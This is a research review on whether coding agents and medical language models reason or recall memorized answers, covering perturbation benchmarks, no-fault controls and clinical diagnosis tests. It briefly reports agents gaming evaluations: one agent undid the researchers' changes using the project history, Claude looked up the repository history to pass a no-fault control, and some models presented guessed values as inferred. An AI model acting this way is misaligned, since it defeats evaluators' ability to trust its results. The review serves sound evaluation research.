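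The agent still reached the right diagnosis in this case, and the renaming only made the fault harder to find. The agent may have worked out the repair from the code, or it may have remembered the repair and kept searching for where it belonged. The lower scores may also be partly due to SchrodingerRepo stopping an agent after 250 actions. A slightly longer search in this case would have counted as a failure even if the agent was close to the right repair.

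### Does the result on new tasks point to memory?

To check whether the changes make any task harder, the researchers also tried them on 110 SWE-rebench tasks that are newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model scored 17.27% with and without the changes, whereas on the old tasks its score had fallen from 46.8% to 35.6%. The researchers conclude that the changes do not make the tasks harder and that the earlier drop came from losing familiar cues.

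The pass rates are weak evidence for this conclusion, because 17.27% of 110 is only 19 tasks. GPT-5.4-mini lost about 24% of its successes on the old tasks, and the same loss here would be four or five tasks. Chance could easily hide a loss of that size. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two equivalent runs of one model on 980 web-development tasks, using a setting that should make its output nearly repeatable. Even so, 11.5% of the tasks changed between pass and fail. At that rate, about 13 of the 110 tasks would change, and the number solved could rise or fall by up to seven by chance. If the new score averages three altered versions, as the old ones do, the margin is closer to six.

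The result is evidence against a loss of 11.2 percentage points, which would be 12 tasks. But a proportional loss is the better comparison, because a model can't lose tasks it never solved. The few new tasks it solved may also have had faults that were easy to find whatever names the code used.

The number of actions is better evidence. The changes increased it by an average of only 8% on the new tasks, compared with 76% on the old ones, counting both solved and unsolved tasks. The increase was also larger in long-established, widely used projects, which models are more likely to have seen in training.

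This still doesn't show that the agents remembered particular bugs. Knowing where Django's model code is counts as familiarity with a project, which Liang and colleagues distinguish from memory of a single task. SchrodingerRepo is fairly good evidence that agents find their way around well-known projects from memory, but much weaker evidence about whether they also remember the diagnosis.

### What renaming takes away

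A careful reasoner would use the information in names. A programmer can guess that `QuerySet` has something to do with database queries, while the new name, `LedgerSuite`, suggests bookkeeping, so it is misleading as well as unfamiliar. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), which compares how people and models understand disguised code, notes that human understanding of programs also depends on cues to meaning. An experienced Django developer would probably work more slowly in the renamed project too.

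*When Names Disappear* (2025) found that changing the names in a program made models worse at predicting its output, even though the names had no effect on that output. It suggests that familiar names trigger recall of memorized pairs of code and results.

Changing code without changing its behavior can also make it harder to diagnose for reasons unrelated to names or memory. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made agents gather information from more files by replacing direct links between files with chains of four intermediate files and moving fixed values into separate data files. They also renamed the file that needed repair and put misleading near-copies beside it.

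The average pass rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to weak reasoning across files. That is a sensible reading, because their changes added work that even a model with no memory of the project would need to do.

### Older and newer Java bugs

In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026), De Koning, Asgari and colleagues looked for memorization by comparing an old set of Java bugs with a newer one. They used metamorphic testing, which checks whether a system's results stay the same after a change that should not affect them. They made nine kinds of small, natural-looking change to the code, such as replacing names with synonyms or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop.

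They gave each model the faulty function, a failing test and the error trace, so it did not have to search a project for the fault. Each model received ten prompts for the original version of a bug and ten for the altered one. The table shows how often a prompt produced a patch that passed the tests:

| Model | Defects4J, original | Defects4J, altered | GitBug-Java, original | GitBug-Java, altered |
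|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 72.4% | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 61.9% | 50.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.2% | 51.4% | 55.3% | 46.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.4% | 36.1% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1% | 19.1% | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 25.6% | 18.7% | – | – |
| StarCoder2 7B | 13.9% | 6.1% | – | – |

All seven models did worse on altered bugs from Defects4J, the older set. On GitBug-Java, the newer set, two of the three models tested did about as well as before the changes. Memorizing more of the old bugs would produce this pattern, but the newer set is a poor control because its results come from 37 bugs for Claude, 17 for GPT-4o and 15 for GPT-4o-mini.

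The newer bugs may have been in the models' training data too, though their fixes had had less time to spread online than fixes for older bugs. The newer bugs date from January to October 2023, and De Koning and colleagues give training cutoffs of October 2023 for the two GPT models and about November 2023 for Claude.

The researchers counted only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in the original version. This also exaggerates the drops, because it favours bugs on which the model got lucky. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of fixing each bug on each attempt. After ten attempts, its average success rate on the bugs it has fixed at least once will be about 15%. On ten more attempts at the same unchanged bugs, the rate would fall back to about 10%. This could explain much of StarCoder2's drop but little of Claude's, because Claude fixed most of its selected bugs repeatedly.

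#### Did models lose more on familiar code?

For the four open models, De Koning and colleagues also checked whether performance fell more on code that was more predictable to the model, which may have seen that code in training. Among the more predictable half of the bugs, the correlation between predictability and the drop in performance was 0.17 for Llama, 0.22 for Mistral, 0.30 for Gemma and 0.40 for StarCoder2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. StarCoder2's result could be due to chance because it had fixed so few bugs.

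These correlations fit the memory explanation, but they are modest. In three of the four models, the drop grew again for the least predictable code, where memory is an unlikely cause. Predictable bugs may also be easier to fix, which would leave more room for the success rate to drop. Comparing the models doesn't support the memory explanation either, since Llama had the largest drop and Ramos and colleagues found little sign of memorization in the Llama 3.1 family.

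Rewriting an `else if` as an `if` inside an `else` was the change most often linked to failure for Claude and GPT-4o. Renaming alone rarely mattered, except for Gemma. Renaming had a much larger effect in SchrodingerRepo, possibly because its agents had to search for the faulty code themselves.

### Planted faults in altered programs

*Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability of Large Language Models* (Haroon, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. The researchers started with 1,307 Python and Java programs, each with a description of what it should do, and planted simple faults, such as a loop that stops one step early or a return statement in the wrong place. If a model identified the faulty line, they altered the program without changing its behaviour and asked the same model to find the fault again. Across 750,013 tasks, the ten models missed 78%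 of the faults they had previously found.

The faults were new, but as with other planted faults, a model that had memorized the correct program could still have noticed where the code differed from it.

Many of the changes were deliberately misleading. One program solves a puzzle in which no two queens on a chessboard may attack each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the bug, a loop that stopped one row too early. The researchers then renamed `solveNQueens` to `howManyQueens` and the variable `board` to `final_result`, and added a false comment saying that the function counted the queens on the board. Claude then blamed a different line. The false comment does not affect the program, but it could mislead a human programmer too.

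Models found 29% of the faults again after misleading changes to variable names, 26% after misleading comments and 20% after the researchers added code that never runs. Shuffling the functions in Java programs cut accuracy by 83%, even though it added nothing false. A fault's position in the file may explain much of that effect. Of the faults that models located correctly, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and only 6% in the last. Shuffling would therefore tend to move those faults later in the file, where the models did worse.

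The 78% figure has the same selection problem as the Java study. Haroon and colleagues kept only the faults that a model had found once, and they don't describe a second attempt on the unchanged program. A model that finds a fault half the time would miss about half of those faults on a second attempt, even if the program stayed the same. Apart from the two Claude models, no model found more than 41% of any type of fault before the changes, so many first answers may have been lucky. Models also had to give the exact line number, so a model that recognized the fault but miscounted the lines would fail.

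### Is a large drop a sign of memory?

Two further studies give reasons to doubt that the size of a drop measures memorization. *HEJ-Robust* (Rabbi and Yang, 2026) tested five small repair models on short Java programs with bugs inserted by hand. Renaming one local variable cut the models' success by 50.5% to 57.3%. Renaming a parameter (a variable that receives a function's input) changed it by anywhere from a 5.9% fall to a 4.7% rise. Both edits alter the text in much the same way, so loss of verbatim recall does not easily explain the difference. These models were also far weaker than current agents, and none repaired more than about 28% of the original bugs in any group.

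Some of the study's changes may also have altered the programs' behaviour. In one published example, Rabbi and Yang put the line `int r = f(s);` inside a block that catches errors. Later code can no longer use `r`, and if `f` fails, the new version hides the error.

Djiré and colleagues replaced more and more variable names with random ones and used the largest sudden fall in performance as a sensitivity score. The score was 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J and 0.5 to 0.8 on other sets of bugs. They take the low score on Defects4J as a sign that the models had learned general patterns, but Ramos and colleagues found the strongest signs of memorization in that same set. The score was highest on ConDefects, which De Koning and colleagues list among the benchmarks built to avoid contamination.

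Djiré and colleagues suggest one way to reconcile these results. A model that has seen very many copies of a bug may recognize it even when some details are different. A small drop would then be compatible with heavy memorization.

### Separating lost memory from fragility

Mahmud and colleagues tested eight agents on 54 tasks, with 20 runs on the original code and 20 on altered versions for each task. The repeated runs let them separate the effect of the changes from ordinary variation, which a single run of each version cannot do. The changes included renaming local variables, but not the files and classes that agents use to navigate the code.

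The drops were much smaller than in most of the other studies. Scores fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of agent and benchmark, but only six drops were larger than chance would readily explain. The largest was 6.7 points, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. Average drops were 1.3 to 1.7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.9 to 3.7 points on SWE-bench Pro. If the main cause were that agents could no longer recall memorized solutions, the drops should have been larger on Verified, whose tasks are older. The smaller drops there are only modest evidence against that explanation, since models may have trained on both benchmarks.

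Some failures in the agents' records had simpler causes. Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a word from the bug report and was distracted by unused text that the researchers had added. Kimi K2.5 wrongly blamed a failing test on one of the researchers' changes and submitted an incorrect patch. MiniMax M2.5 found the changes in the project's history and undid them, so researchers also need to hide that history for the test to be sound.

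A convincing test for lost memory would make the same neutral changes to old and held-out tasks of similar difficulty, and also rerun the unchanged versions. Any extra loss on the old tasks would be evidence of memory. If results varied as much as in *WatchPoint*, the test would need about 500 held-out tasks, with one run of each version, to detect a 24% loss from a starting score of 17%. More runs per task, or easier tasks, would reduce that number.

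Researchers can also control what a model has memorized by deliberately training it on the test questions, much as Epstein controlled what his pigeons had learned. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) did this with models that answer questions about images. Scores dropped by up to 46% on altered versions of the questions for models trained on the originals, but stayed comparatively stable for the other models. The same experiment with bugs would show how large a drop memorization causes in debugging.

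Renamed projects also offer a more direct sign of memory. If an agent working in the altered version of Django searches for `QuerySet`, a name it has not seen in the task, it almost certainly learned that name in training. Counting such cases could reveal memory even in runs where the agent finds the bug.

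## Does the diagnosis change when the code looks the same but behaves differently?

Renaming or reordering code doesn't change the correct diagnosis, so a model that always gave the familiar one would still score perfectly. To catch such a model, researchers use edits that change what the code does, like the one that moved the fault in the calendar bug but left the user's complaint the same.

Researchers also edit medical questions this way and use such edits to check models' explanations, but with code they can run tests to confirm that the behaviour changed.

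### One operator in a textbook function

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle item and discarding the half that can't contain the target. Many programming textbooks include a version of it. In this one, a single operator is wrong:

```python
def find(items, target):
    lo, hi = 0, len(items) - 1
    while lo <= hi:
        mid = (lo + hi) // 2
        if items[mid] == target:
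            return mid
        if items[mid] > target:
            lo = mid + 1
        else:
            hi = mid - 1
    return -1
```

A user reports that `find([1, 3], 3)` returns -1, meaning "not found", instead of 1. Writing `while lo < hi`, a common mistake in binary search, would produce the same result because the search would end with one item unchecked. A model that relies on recall would therefore probably identify the loop condition as the bug, even though the `<=` here is correct. A model that traces the code would find that the middle item, 1, is smaller than 3, so the search should continue to the right. The `>` sends it left instead, where no items remain.

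As with other planted faults, a model that has memorized the correct version could restore it, or even name the faulty line, without tracing the code.

A stronger test uses a case where the version the model remembers is wrong. For example, if the function's description says that the list runs from largest to smallest, the code above is correct, and a model that changes the comparison back to the `<` it remembers breaks it.

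### Telling harmful edits from harmless ones

*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) introduced CETBench, a benchmark that uses both kinds of edit. The model must decide whether two programs always produce the same output. The programs are solutions to programming-contest problems, with up to five edits per pair.

Each of the seven types of edit has a harmless and a harmful version. For example, the harmless version of one edit reverses the condition of an `if` statement and swaps the two blocks of code that follow, so the program behaves the same. The harmful version reverses the condition but leaves the blocks where they were. The researchers kept a harmful edit only if it made at least one of the contest's tests fail.

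The table shows results for pairs that started as two identical copies of a program:

| Model | Correct after harmless edits | Correct after harmful edits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 98.0% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.5% | 93.0% |

DeepSeek-Coder called almost every pair equivalent, including 98% of the pairs that solved entirely different problems. It would therefore look like the best of these models if they were tested only on harmless edits.

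The larger models clearly responded to the edits, but some edits were easy to spot. For example, renaming a variable in one place but not another often leaves a name that the program never defines. GPT-4o handled this type best, and on a separate set without it, the model caught 75.5% of the harmful edits.

A model can also be right for the wrong reason. When a pair contained two differently written solutions, one with a harmful edit, GPT-5.1 correctly called them different 92.6% of the time. But it also called nearly half of such pairs different before the edit, so it would have got many of the edited pairs right without detecting the edit. When Oza and colleagues read the models' explanations, they found that some models pointed to the difference between the two algorithms and missed the error the researchers had introduced.

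Further training on a mix of edited and unedited pairs raised DeepSeek-Coder's score on harmful edits from zero to 89.0%, and the model still got 91.4% of harmless edits right. The original zero was therefore due more to a default answer than to a fixed limit of the model. However, the model may have learned only to recognize these seven types of edit.

CETBench is also easier than debugging in one respect, because the model is given both versions of the code. It can find the edit by comparing them and only has to judge whether the edit changes the code's behavior. A programmer with a bug report usually has only the faulty version.

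### Changing the rules of the language

Researchers can also leave a program unchanged and change what its symbols mean. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) popularized this approach in *Reasoning or Reciting?* with 11 tasks, including arithmetic, chess and programming, that models usually did under familiar rules. They gave each task a variant that kept the general procedure but changed the rules, because a model with a general method should do about equally well on both.

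Researchers invented a language called ThonPy, which is identical to Python except that it counts positions from 1 instead of 0. The expression `"qrstu"[4]` gives `u` in Python and `t` in ThonPy. They asked GPT-4 to work step by step and predict what short programs would print, using 113 test cases where the two languages give different results. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time for Python and 24.8% for ThonPy.

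GPT-4 might have misunderstood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check made of simple lookups like the one above. GPT-4 got 90.9% of them right, but occasional slips could still explain most of its drop in accuracy. If each lookup has a 90.9% chance of being right, a program that makes 11 independent lookups will come out right only 35% of the time, and GPT-4 kept about 34% of its Python accuracy. The slips would still be a sign of habit, since GPT-4 got 99.7% of the same kind of lookup right in ordinary Python, but GPT-4 would be applying the new rule most of the time rather than ignoring it.

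The chess result is harder to explain this way. The researchers swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked GPT-4 whether short openings were legal. Its accuracy fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, close to the 50% it would get by guessing, even though it correctly answered every question about where the pieces stood.

GPT-4 also did better on the more familiar of the altered rules. It added two-digit numbers correctly 98% of the time in ordinary base 10, 74% in base 16, which programmers use often, and 39% in base 9, which hardly anyone uses. Base 16 has more digits to keep track of, so difficulty alone would not explain why GPT-4 did better in it than in base 9. With 16 worked examples, its base-9 accuracy rose to 88%, which suggests that it had much of the necessary ability but did not apply it reliably. Wu and colleagues concluded that one model can both reason and recite.

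#### What newer models do

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, ran a similar test on models newer than GPT-4. They gave each model a program in a small C-like language, along with formal rules for what every symbol does, and asked for the final values of the program's variables. In one condition, they swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that `+` meant subtraction and `<` meant "greater than". In another, they replaced the operators and keywords with characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, an ancient alphabet that models have rarely encountered.

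The table shows accuracy on 162 programs that people had written, typically about 19 lines long:

| Model | Ordinary symbols | New symbols | Swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (step by step) | 78% | 38% | 2% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 84% | 41% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 82% | 71% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94% | 97% |

The new symbols control for difficulty. A model has to consult the rules in both altered conditions, but only the swapped symbols have a familiar meaning that could mislead it. o3-mini's score fell 16 points with the new symbols and 59 with the swapped symbols, so most of the larger drop probably came from the symbols' old meanings. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no trouble with either.

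Gemini's success did not extend to much longer programs. On computer-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, it scored 69% with ordinary symbols, 49% with new symbols and 26% with swapped symbols. A model that can ignore a symbol's familiar meaning in a 19-line program may still revert to that meaning in a long one.

How researchers write the rules can matter as much as swapping them. QwQ scored 71% on the short programs with one formal notation, but 7% with another that broke each calculation into smaller steps. Thimmaiah and colleagues had checked with multiple-choice questions that most models could read both notations. QwQ could evidently follow swapped rules sometimes, so its 7% score is poor evidence that it lacked the ability.

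### Working back from a symptom to a hidden cause

Predicting what a program will do under new rules requires only forward calculation. A diagnosis usually also requires working backwards, from what happened to what must have caused it. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, point out that the tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* leave this step out, and they designed a test that includes it. The following invented function works like theirs:

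```python
def f(x, r):
    if r > 3:
        return x + r
    return x * r
```

Suppose the model knows that `f(2, r)` returned 6 but does not know `r`, and it is asked what the function would have returned if `x` had been 5 and `r` had stayed the same. If `r` is above 3, then 2 + `r` = 6, so `r` is 4 and the answer is 9. Otherwise 2 × `r` = 6, so `r` is 3 and the answer is 15. Both values of `r` fit the evidence, so a complete answer has to include 9 and 15.

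In the comparison version, the model is given the value of `r` and only has to run the function again. Strong models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet were 25–40% less accurate when they had to infer the hidden value. The amount of hidden information also made a large difference. o4-mini gave the complete set of answers for 90.2% of one group of functions with a single hidden input, but for 42.3% of a group with three.

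Memorization is unlikely to explain this gap, because the researchers generated the functions from templates and used the same function in both versions of a question. The gap is better evidence that working backwards was hard for these models. Debugging also requires working backwards, since a bug report gives a result and leaves out the cause. On complicated problems, some models picked a value for the hidden input and carried on as if they had inferred it, and a model that did this while debugging would present a guess as a diagnosis.

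Vashishtha and colleagues also tried to teach the skill to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using functions with simple `if` statements. Training it to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions raised its score on such functions from 13.9% to 59.0%, but its score on functions with `while` loops fell from 3.3% to 2.1%. The model had apparently learned a method for one type of problem that it couldn't apply to the other. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers, raised the two scores to 67.8% and 8.1%, although the second is still very low.

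### When nothing is wrong

A model that reports a fault in every program will never miss a faulty one. A no-fault control detects this habit by giving the model a problem where the correct answer is to change nothing, because the bug is absent or already fixed. One example is the binary search for a list sorted in descending order.

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents often changed code that already contained the fix. The test resembles the inverted trap tube, except that an unnecessary edit can do harm. The researchers did not count changes to comments, documentation or tests against an agent, so it could add a test to confirm the repair and still pass.

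The wording of the instructions had a large effect on how often agents left the repaired code alone:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is absent | 80.5% | 88.5% |

An agent that tries to reproduce a bug (make it happen again) in repaired code should discover that the bug is gone, yet the instruction to reproduce it did not help by itself. The agents' records suggest why. Claude recognized that the bug was gone about as often with the third instruction (79.5% of runs) as with the fourth (81.0%), but with the third it more often edited the code anyway.

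Many of the unnecessary edits therefore followed a correct diagnosis. An agent may correctly diagnose that the bug is gone but still submit a patch because it interprets the task as requiring one. Researchers who use a no-fault control to study diagnosis should ask the agent whether the bug is present and score that answer separately from the edit.

Memory of the original fix does not explain most of the edits either. In 87.1% of Claude's runs with unnecessary edits, it changed something related to the report instead of the reported problem. These figures come from another model's classification of the records, which agreed only moderately with human judgments.

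An agent could pass the control without tracing the code, because the project's history was available and its latest entry was the repair. Claude checked the history in 63.8% of the runs in which it correctly left the code alone and in 31.4% of the other runs, so some of its successes may have come from lookup. When the researchers removed the history and also left Claude to install the software it needed, its success rate fell from 65.0% to 50.0%.

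Gloaguen and colleagues argue that their test avoids contamination completely because a memorized patch is the wrong answer. This is true of a model that recites the patch, but a model that remembers it could also recognize it in the file and conclude that nothing is left to do.

### Is an altered task a fair test?

As with renamed code, an altered task may simply be harder. *Reasoning or Reciting?* acknowledges this and gives the example of base 11, which has one more digit than base 10. The new symbols in the experiment by Thimmaiah and colleagues answer this objection well because they make the task unfamiliar without making it misleading.

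For debugging, the matching control is to make the same operator change in a textbook function and in a newly written one of similar length and structure.

Some altered tasks are also unnatural. Nobody writes software in a language where `+` subtracts, so a model could fail that test and still be useful. This objection is weaker for the other tests, because several real programming languages count from 1, reversed comparisons are ordinary mistakes, and maintainers often deal with reports of bugs that someone has already fixed.

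People may do worse on altered tasks too. Wu and colleagues suggested that people might struggle under time pressure but could adapt with enough time, and Oza and colleagues wrote that humans can easily spot the harmful edits in CETBench. Neither group tested its claim. Giving programmers the same problems, with and without a time limit, would show whether the tasks are reasonable, but not how the model solves them. If programmers missed the reversed operator as often as a model did, both probably relied on the function looking familiar instead of working through its code.

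A model may also treat an unusual instruction as a mistake. If researchers tell it that `+` subtracts, it might treat the rule as a typo. Similarly, a bug report implies that there is a bug. Researchers can reduce this problem by stating that the unusual rule is intentional, or that there may be no bug, and by asking the model to restate the rule before it starts. Editing the code itself mostly avoids the problem, because the model receives no strange instruction and only has to read the operator in the code.

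## Do models reason when they diagnose patients and failing computer systems?

A coding benchmark can test a repair by running the code. A diagnosis of a patient or a failed web service is harder to check, so researchers usually compare the model's answer with a recorded one. Many medical benchmarks also list the possible answers, which gives the model extra cues. As in code repair, researchers can still run controls that withhold the evidence, change a decisive detail, or apply a simple rule to the same cases.

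### Exam questions with the right answer removed

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models work through medical exam questions or match them to familiar answers. They sampled 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard benchmark, and replaced the correct option, such as "Reassurance", with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether the new option was correct, and the final test had 68 questions. Six models were prompted to reason step by step and answered both versions.

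| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points | Fewer correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 | 26 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the medical problem is the same. They take the drop in performance as a sign of pattern matching. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, had the smallest drops.

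But the altered questions are also harder for a reason unrelated to medicine. Exams usually include the intended answer, so a model normally only has to pick the best option. Here it has to decide that even the best remaining option is wrong. People may have similar trouble, since *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports parallel patterns in people and models on questions of this kind. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) also finds that apparent mistakes about how urgently patients need care come from the multiple-choice format.

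The new option can also hide bad reasoning. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) found that GPT-4o correctly chose "Something else" after faulty reasoning in about 11% of its flawed answers to multiple-choice questions.

The test also doesn't reliably detect memorization. A model that had memorized the original question and its answer, "Reassurance", could correctly choose "None of the other answers" because "Reassurance" is no longer in the list. The drop is therefore better evidence that models depend on the options than that they have memorized the questions.

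A useful control would replace a wrong option with "None of the other answers" and keep the right one. If accuracy fell just as far, the format would explain the drop. Bedi and colleagues do not report this control.

### Answering without the evidence

Researchers can also remove the evidence and see how often a model still answers correctly. *PersianMedQA* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash four answer options without the question. The model chose correctly 35.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It did best on medical ethics (46.8%), where phrases such as "informed consent" often mark the right answer. Cues like these are too weak to explain a score of 80% or 90%.

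*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested models on 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images. Without them, all the models still scored well above the 20% expected by chance. The paper attributes this to memorized questions or to cues such as how common each diagnosis is.

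Chance is a low baseline here, though, because a physician who couldn't see the image would also guess the most common disease that fits the patient's age and symptoms. Physicians' scores on the same questions without images would show how much of the models' success such guessing doesn't explain.

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore searched six sets of image questions for cues such as the wording of the options, writing on the image or a visible medical device. They then repaired questions without changing the medical point or the correct answer. If a model scores lower after a repair, it was probably using the cue even though it could see the image. They caution that their results don't mean models never use images.

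### Changing the decisive finding

The meaning-changing edits that researchers make to code have a close equivalent in medicine, where a single finding can change the diagnosis. How far it should do so depends on how common the finding is in each disease:

odds of A over B after the finding = odds before × P(finding | A) / P(finding | B)

Suppose a patient's symptoms make disease A four times as likely as disease B, and a test then gives a result that is 20 times as common in B. The odds of A over B become 4/20, so B is now five times as likely as A. A model that recalls the usual diagnosis for the symptoms would still answer A. A result equally common in both diseases should not change the odds, but a model that relies on loose associations might change its answer anyway.

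*Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) tested whether models respond to irrelevant findings by removing fields from patient records, marking them as unspecified or replacing them with administrative text. In hernia cases, entries about skin and rashes could shift a model's diagnosis towards skin disease or allergy, and deleting those entries could shift it back to hernia.

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to decisive findings. The name refers to the Einstellung effect, the habit of applying a familiar solution where it no longer fits. The benchmark has 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The first case in each pair is a typical case of one disease. In the second, a language model replaced only the findings that separate this disease from a close rival, so that the rival became the correct diagnosis. Four physicians checked 1,500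 pairs and found 96.1% of them sound.

Chen and colleagues counted how often a model that had diagnosed the first case correctly repeated that diagnosis for the second. They tested 17 models and agents, and report that leading models were accurate on the typical cases but often repeated the old diagnosis on the altered ones. In more than 35% of its errors, GPT-5 ignored the decisive findings. In most of its other errors, it mentioned them but analysed them too little or explained them away.

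#### New cases written by clinicians

*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) uses cases that clinicians wrote from scratch, so models are unlikely to recall them word for word. A team of three wrote 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children, in the voice of the patient or parent. One begins with a ten-day-old baby who is refusing to eat. The second case in each pair alters as few details as possible to change the correct diagnosis.

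| Model | Original case correct | Altered case wrong, if original was correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 25.8% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 25.6% | 57.6% |
| Nemotron 120B | 72.4% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.0% | 40.0% | 45.6% |
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 50.4% | 27.2% |

The middle column counts every wrong answer, including ones unrelated to the original diagnosis. Adewuyi and colleagues treat it as a measure of how often models fall into a trap, but it overstates how often models repeated the original diagnosis.

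The counts for GPT-4o, which could consult medical reference texts, give another reason for caution. GPT-4o got the altered case right in 107 of the 167 pairs where it had diagnosed the original correctly, and in 32 of the 50 where it had not, a rate of 64% in both groups. If the main problem were that GPT-4o fell back on the familiar diagnosis, it should have done worse on the altered case where it had diagnosed the original correctly. The equal rates suggest that many of the altered cases were harder, although differences in difficulty between pairs could hide some of this effect.

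#### Findings that arrive one at a time

Physicians rarely receive all the evidence at once. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) presents findings in sequence and inserts a misleading one at different points. In one case, a patient has hearing loss and changes to the eardrum. The misleading finding is an abnormal result on a test of how the eardrum moves, which makes fluid in the middle ear plausible. Microscopy later reveals branching fungal threads, showing that the real cause is a ball of fungus.

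A good diagnostician might reasonably suspect fluid at first, then change the diagnosis after the microscopy. A model that named the fungus before the microscopy would be correct without enough evidence, possibly because it had memorized a published report of the case. A test that scored only the final answer would rate both equally.

### How do models compare with physicians?

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial that provides some of the best evidence in the models' favour. Fifty physicians worked through written cases based on real patients. All had their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and the next steps.

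Access to GPT-4 barely helped the physicians, whose median score was 76% with it and 74% without it. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who had only their usual resources. Nobody had published the cases, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorized them. It may well have recognized typical descriptions of the diseases, as the physicians presumably did.

The trial used only a few cases, and someone had already selected the relevant information for each, so neither the physicians nor GPT-4 had to decide what to ask or which test to order. GPT-4 is far behind current models, which may do better on cases like these than GPT-4 did in the trial.

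The results on MamaBench's original cases also favour the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed 82% of them correctly, and the set of paired original and altered cases covers 371 conditions. Adewuyi and colleagues did not test physicians on the same cases, so we can't tell whether the model's failures on the altered cases are unusual.

*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedEvalArena, a benchmark that researchers can regenerate to keep its medical questions new. However, new questions about known diseases will still resemble textbook cases.

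### How engineers trace a failure to its cause

Large websites often consist of many small programs called services, each with one job. When one service fails, the services that depend on it start producing errors too. Root-cause analysis means finding where the failure began. In benchmarks for this task, the model usually has to name the faulty component, whereas DDBench requires it to repair the source code.

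Engineers rely on three main kinds of record. Metrics are measurements over time, such as memory use or requests per minute. Traces record a request's path from service to service and how long each step took. Logs are the timestamped messages that programs write as they run.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, describe a case in an online shop where requests to a service called `inventory` stopped reaching any running program. Another service, `cart`, needs `inventory` to check what is in stock. The records showed the following changes:

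- **Metrics:** the error rate of `cart` rose from 1.7% to 32.5%, while requests to `inventory` fell from about 1,450 a minute to none.
- **Traces:** calls from `cart` were failing.
- **Logs:** the number of lines in which `cart` reported a refused connection to `inventory` rose from 43 to 609.

To find the real cause, an engineer has to notice which connection failed and then check why `inventory` had stopped producing output. Someone who looked only for errors would wrongly blame `cart`, since `inventory` produced none.

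### How far can a simple rule get?

Before language models were used to diagnose failing computer systems, researchers had developed complex statistical and machine-learning methods for the task. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared some of these methods with a deliberately simple rule, SimpleRCA, in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*. SimpleRCA raises an alert when a metric leaves its normal range, when a service becomes much slower, or when its logs contain unusually many words such as "ERROR". It then picks the service with the most alerts as the cause.

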